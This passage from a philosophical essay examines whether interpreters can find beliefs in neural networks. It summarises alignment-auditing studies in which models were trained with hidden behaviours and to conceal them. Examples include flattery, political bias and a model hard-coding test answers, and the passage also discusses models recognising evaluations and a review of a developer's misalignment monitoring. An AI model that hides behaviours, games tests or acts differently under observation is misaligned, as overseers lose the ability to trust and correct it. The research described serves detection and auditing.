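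The successful teams had the training data as well as the model's weights, and the data may have mattered more, so their success may support the argument from full access less than it seems to. Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the same task to AI auditors. The auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the suspect model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained on other text. The tool may therefore have worked partly as a way to search the training data.

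Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to separate the two advantages. They trained their describing system on general text, without the invented documents, and gave it to AI auditors that could not see the training data either. Some auditors still found the root cause, which was that the model had learned that its habits exploited errors in reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

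The setup favoured the new tool in two ways. The researchers chose a layer in which earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, and a describing system trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This was fair because the old rules had undervalued such evidence, but auditors without internal tools could not benefit. Even so, the tool revealed information that the model held but did not disclose, though it did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the auditors found.

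Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or arguing against AI regulation. They planted each behaviour either with invented documents describing it or with transcripts showing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of suitable replies alone or with examples plus a penalty for confessing. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

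An AI auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time on average. The next table shows how much this rate changed when the auditor also had one of five internal tools.

| How researchers planted the behaviour | How they discouraged confessions | Change in success rate with an internal tool |
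|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples | from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Examples | almost none (about 34%) |
| Documents | Penalties | down 3.5 percentage points |
| Transcripts | Penalties | down 3.8 percentage points |

The best results came from tools that had a second AI system write many varied prompts. One used plain text completion, in which the suspect model continues text outside the usual chat format, and raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. Two others reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of these tools needs activations, although ordinary customers of a closed model may not be able to use the model in these ways.

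Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. For one model that argued against AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an Activation Oracle. However, it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that had no internal access. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped there. The auditor succeeded in 15 attempts with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

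One internal tool, which pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

The experiment compares particular tools used by a particular auditor, so it does not show that internals contain less information than behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues expect better auditors to get more out of the tools. The task was also to name a behaviour, which an auditor can often do by getting the model to show it. In the reward-model audits, the task was to find out what the model knew about its own habits, and the internal descriptions helped. This suggests that internal access may be more useful for finding beliefs than for finding habits, although the evidence on beliefs comes from a single model.

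Internal tools can also reveal a change before it appears in the model's output. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing how a fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original's. The method could recover the purpose of the fine-tuning before the model had produced any text. On a test for harmful fine-tuning, it beat a method without internal access, but not the best existing methods for comparing models.

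### Does interpretability need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers who look for beliefs inside language models are starting in the wrong place. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and plan the whole case around it without believing it. Within the trial, her acceptance has nearly all the effects that a belief would. To tell the two apart, we have to see what she does when the evidence or the stakes change, such as whether she would lend the client her car.

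A probe that finds a model treating a sentence as true could have found either belief or acceptance. Friedman and Duede think that present probes are too coarse to separate the two, and that even designing suitable training examples would be a research project in itself. The problem arises in practice. The gravity model relied on the inverse cube law in one setting and rejected it in another, which resembles acceptance more than stable belief.

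Friedman and Duede compare studying language models to research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field. Scientists had mapped in detail how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body, but they realized that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they tested those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. Friedman and Duede want researchers to study language models in a similar way, by varying the prompts, tools, conversation length and training, and then to look inside with hypotheses based on what they have seen.

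A reply can start from Goldstein and Levinstein's observation that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but "perfect internal access". An auditor can probe a model in every setting that Friedman and Duede want to vary, not just on isolated sentences about the size of China. She can raise the stakes or add evidence, then record whether the representation changes along with the choice.

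Behavioural evidence also has a weakness, because a model may act differently when it recognizes a test. To learn from its behaviour in a realistic setting, an auditor needs to know whether the model takes the setting to be real, and its words may not reveal this. The measurements of Opus 4.6 are useful for this reason. We also could not decide between the two readings of Karl's umbrella by observing more behaviour of the same kind.

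The reply shows that behaviour cannot replace internal evidence, but Friedman and Duede do not claim that it can. They accept that work on internals can produce important results and deny only that it provides most of the explanation. The best internal studies support them on method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trusted their measure of test awareness because it changed when they made the prompts more realistic, which is the kind of variation in context that Friedman and Duede recommend. Lewis would have agreed too, because under his principles of fit, a state inside Karl could not count as a belief if it had no connection to anything he might do.

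Friedman and Duede go further and suggest that we can answer many practical questions without deciding whether models have beliefs. They cite a study by Jiayi Geng and colleagues in which models gave different opinions and made different choices after long discussions or reading. A developer can act on that result whatever the models believed, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sincere still has to ask whether it has beliefs.

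### A developer's own assessment

Anthropic has the weights, the training records and the staff who developed many of these tools. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* assessed whether its models might cause a catastrophe because their aims differ from what their developers intended. The company rated this risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

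Anthropic claims in the report that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that the company does not know about. Three of its four arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad results, and the way it trained these particular models. Only the fourth relies on its assessment of the finished models, so even for the company with the best access, much of the case depends on the models' history. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

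METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a review of this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

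Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers did not examine the models themselves, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. They therefore assessed only the evidence Anthropic presented, which may be less than it could have gathered with more time. But Anthropic had good reason to present its strongest evidence on this question, so if reading its models' activations could have settled what the models were aiming at, the report would probably have shown it.

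### AI systems as auditors

People cannot read every activation of a large network, and a human team cannot play the same auditing game twice, because after the first time it knows the answer. AI auditors have neither problem. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of 13 sets of tools 16 times on each of 56 models, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

The auditors were still limited in how they used their tools and evidence. In two thirds of their attempts with a text completion tool, they never used it. When they had summaries of earlier tests, they questioned the model only about a third as often as they did without them, and often pursued whatever the summaries suggested. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features connected with the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue.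 But the auditors didn't think of the right hypothesis, which they could have checked easily, and went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

More information sometimes made auditors less successful. In the reward-model audits, auditors who could search all the training data did less well than those who could search only the pretraining text. The first group apparently assumed that the problem had arisen late in training, so they mainly searched the later data and missed the invented documents, which were in the pretraining text. Auditors with limited time have to choose where to look, so extra information can hurt them in a way that it could never hurt Lewis's interpreter.

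A better AI auditor will make fewer of these mistakes, and some may disappear with the next model. A faster one can test many more hypotheses. But AI auditors face the same number of possible prompts as people do, and the same hardness results for circuits apply to both.

People also have to decide whether to believe AI auditors. In several of these studies, one model questioned another, a third described its activations, and a fourth judged whether the answer was right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the judges by hand, on 186 descriptions in one case, where the judge agreed with them 97% of the time, and on 22 audit reports in another. They did not check every verdict, which would have removed the advantage of using AI. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, although Claude is the model family being assessed.

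If an AI auditor has beliefs and aims of its own, its reports are evidence only if it is competent and honest, and we would have to interpret the auditor to find that out. Researchers can partly avoid this regress by testing auditors on models with planted secrets, since they already know the right answers. But fine-tuning a model to have a single secret leaves unusually clear traces in its activations, and a belief that developed gradually over trillions of words of training text may be much harder to find. Nobody yet has a set of networks with known beliefs of that kind to test auditors on.

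## Whether an interpreter's limits bear on what a system believes

Suppose these limits leave some networks too hard for auditors to interpret, however good the tools become. Those networks might have beliefs that we would never know. But if a system has beliefs only when someone could work out what they are, those networks would have none.

An extreme case makes it easier to compare philosophers' answers. Suppose a network assigns ships to berths in a port. Under the right principles, one set of beliefs and desires fits the network well, and every other set fits badly. The fastest possible search for that interpretation, using all the computers in the world, would take 20 billion years, which is longer than the universe's current age of about 13.8 billion years.

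The case has two versions. In the first, the interpretation would fit on three pages, and a clerk who found them by luck could use them to predict the network's next decision in a minute. A cipher key can be even shorter and harder to find. In the second, the interpretation is unusable even for someone who has it, because each prediction takes another 20 billion years to work out.

### States that do their work unidentified

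On Elliott's reading, Lewis was a functionalist. For a functionalist, how long the search takes does not affect what a system believes, because a state can play its causal role whether or not anyone identifies it. Elliott sets out Lewis's method in four steps. We first state the principles that connect attitudes with evidence, behaviour and each other, and then turn them into definitions without mental vocabulary. Next, we look for the physical states that come closest to playing the defined roles in creatures of Karl's kind. Finally, we check which of those states Karl is in.

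The definitions work like this. Suppose common-sense psychology dealt with only three mental states, L, M and N, and let $T(L, M, N)$ be everything it contains about them. Replacing the names with variables gives

$$T(x, y, z).$$

M is then the second state in the trio that makes this formula true, or nearly true. Very roughly, the belief that berth 4 is full might be the state that radio reports and camera images of a ship in berth 4 typically cause, and that typically makes the network send other ships elsewhere if it wants to unload them quickly. "Wants" is a mental word too, so we have to define the belief and the desire together.

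Finding out what the network believes requires searching for these states, but they had their roles before the search began. The network can send a ship to berth 9 because it believes that berth 4 is full, even if it would take someone 20 billion years to confirm that it has this belief.

In 1994 Lewis called himself "a robust realist about beliefs and desires", which he thought of as inner causes of behaviour. The "myth of interpretivism", as Elliott calls it, is that Lewis took Karl's beliefs to consist in patterns in how Karl responds to evidence. Lewis described a theory of that kind as behaviourist that same year. In a letter he called his own 1974 paper "too behaviouristic", because it had started as a conversation with Davidson in which he had granted too much common ground. On Elliott's reading, Lewis used the principles of interpretation as "just a framing device" for describing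 causal roles, whereas Davidson thought that having certain beliefs just is being interpretable as having them.

As with Lewis's faulty calculator, a functionalist can classify a state by what it does in other systems of the same kind. If engineers cut the cable that carries the network's decisions to the harbour, the network can still believe that berth 4 is full, because the same activations divert ships in copies with working cables.

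A follower of Davidson might object that other people must be able to discover what someone believes and means. People communicate, so an ordinary interpreter must be able to get the evidence for what they mean. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* rejects this limit. Bees see ultraviolet light, and it would be absurd to deny that they perceive ultraviolet colours because our eyes can't detect them. We can ascribe such perceptions because we know some optics. But once an interpreter may use optics, there is no principled way to exclude other physical facts, any of which might turn out to be relevant.

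This argument is convincing about limits on evidence, but an interpreter with full access to a network's weights already has all the evidence and lacks only time. Someone could consistently hold that an interpreter may use any fact but must be able to finish the interpretation. Still, the reason for ignoring our poor eyesight seems to apply to slow computers too, since both are facts about us and don't change what goes on inside a bee or a network.

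A functionalist has a reason to doubt the unusable interpretation. Sutter and colleagues proved that a complicated enough decoding can match almost any algorithm with a network. If it takes 20 billion years to pick out the supposed belief that berth 4 is full, the "state" may be a long list of unrelated activation patterns that share no typical causes or effects. In that case, the interpretation would be wrong because nothing in the network plays the role of that belief. The length of the search would only be evidence of this.

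### How ideal is the Ideal Interpreter?

Interpretivism, in Byrne's strict sense, ties belief to the judgement of an Ideal Interpreter. Byrne compares this with the idea that something is morally good if and only if an idealized, impartial human observer would judge it good. Many people find it hard to accept moral facts that nobody could discover, and an interpretivist feels the same about undiscoverable beliefs. Byrne points out that such a claim only links the facts to the judgements. Holding that the interpreter's verdict *makes* it true that Karl believes something goes a step further.

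Either way, the port network's beliefs depend on how ideal the interpreter is. Byrne describes two candidates. The Homely Interpreter, drawn from Dennett's work, uses the methods we all use on each other, but with unlimited concentration, an excellent memory and no mistakes about the physical facts. She has to observe her subject, at least on film. Giving her a physical description instead would be like giving someone a list of the colour patches on a canvas and asking whether the painting is beautiful. A weights file is much like that list, so full access would help her mainly by letting her watch the network in more situations. The Radical Interpreter, drawn from Davidson's work, is more like a scientist in a strange land who notes that someone says "es regnet" when it is raining. She could work alone in her laboratory from written data.

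Unlimited concentration might seem to give either of them 20 billion years. The philosopher Crispin Wright rules out defining the interpreter as someone with whatever it takes to get beliefs right, because her verdicts would then be correct by definition. Extra time would not make interpretivism trivial in this way, because she would still have to work out the beliefs from the evidence.

But granting the interpreter unlimited computation creates a different problem for interpretivists. If the principles of interpretation are exact rules, she only reports the beliefs that the rules pick out. We could then leave her out of the theory and say that Karl's beliefs are the ones the rules pick out. By Byrne's criterion, a theory that can do without its interpreter is not a form of interpretivism.

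If the interpreter has only a human lifetime, she never finds the port network's interpretation, so the network has no beliefs, even in the version where the interpretation fits on three pages. Then a clerk who found those pages by luck and used them successfully for 30 years would be wrong to think they described what the network believed, which is hard to accept.

An interpretivist could reply that interpretation has no exact rules. Perhaps it takes judgement, as assessing a painting does, and no calculation could replace a human verdict. The interpreter would then be indispensable again, but extra computing power would do little to help her, and it would be unclear how she would use 20 billion years.

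Byrne's own objections are different, and full access weakens some of them. Suppose you notice a rabbit while walking through a forest, give no sign of it and soon forget it. You believed there was a rabbit ahead, but to ascribe that belief, an interpreter has to know what you would have done in other circumstances, for example if a rabbit hunter on the path had questioned you. Byrne objects that ordinary interpreters don't have a vast store of such knowledge. An auditor with full access to a network can acquire it piece by piece, by restoring the network to the moment when it received a picture of a rabbit, adding the hunter's question and reading the reply.

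Byrne also describes a believer with extraordinary senses who is convinced that nobody is interpreting him, but who would notice any interpreter and change his mind. An auditor can avoid this problem with a network by studying a recording of its activations after the run, when she can no longer affect what it believed at the time. But such advantages make her even less like the friend or anthropologist whose ordinary success made interpretivism attractive.

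Byrne also considers a weaker claim, that the subject has every belief the interpreter ascribes but may have others she misses. This claim suits real auditors better. It leaves open whether the port network has beliefs, since an interpreter who runs out of time has not shown that it has none.

### A pattern that nobody could use

Dennett's work suggests a better reason to think that limits like ours matter. In a 1979 passage that Byrne quotes, Dennett wrote that being a true believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires. On this view, belief is a pattern whose point is to let creatures with limited time make good predictions with little effort.

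In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald say that a hypothesis about what something believes or wants explains behaviour well if it is accurate, makes predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and makes those predictions easy to derive. The hypothesis that an apple wants to fall does badly, because we can tell when the apple wants this only by seeing it fall. But if we suppose that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy a cup, that she won't want more after drinking a lot, and that she may want some again tomorrow, so this hypothesis does well. Atomic physics is more accurate, but these predictions would be too hard for anyone to derive from it.

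This is a strong argument against the unusable interpretation. Anyone who wants to know where the network will send the next ship can run the network and find out in a second, whereas getting the same answer from the interpretation would take 20 billion years. The interpretation saves no work and helps nobody understand the network, so it has none of the advantages that make talk of beliefs worthwhile. A functionalist can still point to causal roles, but someone who thinks belief is a predictive pattern has no reason to call these states beliefs.

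For an interpretation to be usable, Lederman and Mahowald require that predictions be easy to derive from the hypothesis, but not that the hypothesis be easy to find. They also stress that people can be wrong about which explanations are good, as ancient animists were about falling apples. A good explanation can therefore exist before anyone thinks of it, and the port network can have beliefs that nobody will ever discover.

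Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, took a similar position, counting a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than copying it out bit by bit, whether or not anyone can find that description. But a short description can be useless in practice. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every possible continuation needs only about a page of code, but it would take far too long to choose even its first move. If the unusable interpretation were similarly short, it could describe a real pattern by Dennett's definition and still fail the requirement that predictions be easy to derive.

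That requirement also leaves open who must find the predictions easy. Suppose an engineer builds a computer so fast that it can draw a prediction from the unusable interpretation in a second. If belief depends on what existing interpreters can use, the network gains beliefs when the computer is built, although nothing in the port has changed. We could instead consider what any possible computer could do, so that the engineer's invention makes no difference. But 20 billion years of work is a finite number of steps, so unless the laws of physics rule out a machine that fast, the requirement no longer excludes the interpretation.

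*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* discusses a more general complaint from Robert Williams. If we take Dennett to be explaining what belief is, then you have beliefs only relative to an interpreter's perspective. That perspective consists partly of the interpreter's own beliefs, which the interpreter has only relative to someone else's perspective, and so on.

A defender of the view that belief is relative to an interpreter might compare belief with legibility, since the same handwriting can be legible to one reader and not to another. The comparison makes the relativity less strange, but the account is still circular, because an interpreter must already have beliefs, whereas we can explain what a reader is without mentioning legibility. The comparison also fits badly with how we use beliefs to explain events. If a captain has to wait outside the harbour because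 the network believes berth 4 is full, the captain has to wait no matter who interprets the network.

The same paper proposes a more modest role for the interpreter. If we interpret a lion, we should be guided by the lion's interests, not by ours. But John Hawthorne has suggested that all agents share an interest in truth, since anyone interested in whether it will rain is also interested in whether it is true that it will rain. An interpreter who relies only on this shared interest does not make beliefs relative to her own concerns. However, this shared interest does not determine how much computation is too much, because a slow interpreter and a fast one are equally interested in the truth.

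The difficulty of finding an interpretation is therefore a poor reason to deny that a network has beliefs. We have a better reason if the interpretation would be useless even to someone who had it, and the best reason if no interpretation fits well. The last possibility is the main concern with actual language models. Goldstein and Levinstein think the main question is whether the models' outputs are stable enough that the best explanation is that the models pursue goals. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive, but the evidence inconclusive.

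### Predicting everything without mentioning beliefs

An interpreter without limits raises the opposite worry, that beliefs may be only a predictive aid for those of us who can't do the full calculation. If she knows every computational fact about the port network, she can predict all its decisions without ascribing any beliefs to it, much as Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone.

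In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers replies that a purely algorithmic explanation would be very hard for people to follow, would not show why the system acted as it did, and might miss generalizations. An interpreter without limits would have no trouble following the explanation, so the reply has to rest on the other two weaknesses.

Suppose the network sends a ship to berth 9. The all-knowing interpreter can trace every multiplication that led to this decision, so in one sense she already knows why it happened. But the multiplications don't show that the network chose berth 9 because it took berth 4 to be full and wanted to avoid a delay. They also don't show whether the network was mistaken about berth 4, since every multiplication could be correct even if that berth was empty.

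The network also diverts ships when it learns from a photograph or a message in Portuguese that berth 4 is full. So does a rival company's network, which has a different architecture and weights. The multiplications in these cases have very little in common, but we can describe what the cases share by saying that each network believed berth 4 was full and wanted to unload the ship quickly.

An interpreter without limits could find every pattern in the facts she has, including the patterns that make up a system's beliefs. She could also predict what the system does without using the concept of belief, but that would not show that the system has no beliefs. In the same way, she could predict the position of every car in a traffic jam without using the concept of a traffic jam.

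Chalmers expects that algorithmic explanations will often predict better than explanations based on beliefs, and he does not claim that belief-based explanations are the only good ones or the best. He is willing to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories if those explain AI systems better.

Lederman and Mahowald need a different reply, because they allow a better explanation to count against the hypothesis that a system has beliefs. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might convince someone for an hour that it has beliefs. But we can predict its behaviour, including its blunders, better by supposing that it looks up its replies in a table. On this account, a simple explanation of a network's behaviour would count against its having beliefs, but a complete explanation that nobody can use would not. Lederman and Mahowald expect explanations of language models' internals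 to stay about as complicated as neuroscience, which has not stopped us from ascribing beliefs to people.

They may be right about large models, but the small network that adds modulo 113 has a simple explanation in terms of rotations around a circle. Given 60 and 60, it outputs 7. Once we understand the rotations, we gain nothing by saying that it believes 7 is the answer.

### One answer or a complete system

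Auditors rarely need a complete interpretation, and Lewis's real-life knower did not seek one either. Nobody has a complete list of even a close relative's beliefs, and most people don't need one.

The harbour master may want to know only whether the network thinks berth 4 is full. Answering this might seem to require interpreting the whole network, since Lewis often treated a whole system of beliefs and desires as the unit that has content. The umbrella example also suggests this.

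But we can answer one question without settling the others if all the good interpretations agree on it. In a sudoku, if a row contains every number except 7, its empty square must be a 7, whatever goes in the rest of the grid. Other squares may stay open until the puzzle is nearly complete. Similarly, the camera images the network has received, its reply when someone asks about berth 4 and its refusal to send ships there may support the same answer under every good interpretation. Whether it cares more about speed or safety may depend on much more than this evidence.

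Even a single answer can be wrong. Byrne describes a man who looks at a cup in good light, says it is there and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He seems to believe that there is a cup on the table, but he may think it is a clever illusion and be hiding his suspicion. As with the rabbit, we need to know what he would have done in other situations, and an auditor has to think of those situations before she can test them.

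Chalmers proposes a kind of log that falls between one answer and a complete system, because it could include only the most significant attitudes. He suggests extending it with *reason logging*, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in producing it, and *mechanism logging*, which would record the internal mechanisms responsible. For the port, a useful log might cover a single day's decisions and the main reasons for each.

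How much an interpreter can learn about a network's beliefs depends on her access to the network and her computing power. The estimates below assume that the network has beliefs and that she has reasonably good principles for ascribing them.

| Interpreter | What she could probably find out | What would probably defeat her |
|---|---|---|
| A customer who can only talk to the network | Ordinary beliefs that it has no reason to hide | Whether it is sincere when it does have a reason |
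| An auditor with full access and a few weeks | Whether it has a particular belief she has thought of, and whether it acts on it | Beliefs that nobody has thought of looking for |
| A developer who also has the training records | Whether a false statement is an honest mistake, in many cases | Beliefs with no obvious source in the records |
| A large team of AI auditors with a data centre | The main judgements and reasons behind a day's decisions | A complete belief system, or proof that a large network has no hidden belief |
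| Lewis's interpreter | Everything that the facts and principles determine | Nothing, since where they run out there is no further fact to find |

The estimate for the AI auditors is the least certain, because no team has yet produced such a log for a large network. Better methods could also move some tasks up the table, letting one auditor do in an afternoon what now takes a team.

A network can be easy to interpret on a particular point even if no bounded interpreter could interpret all of it. Interpreting the whole port network would take anyone longer than the present age of the universe, but the harbour master might find out within a few hours that it believes berth 4 is full.
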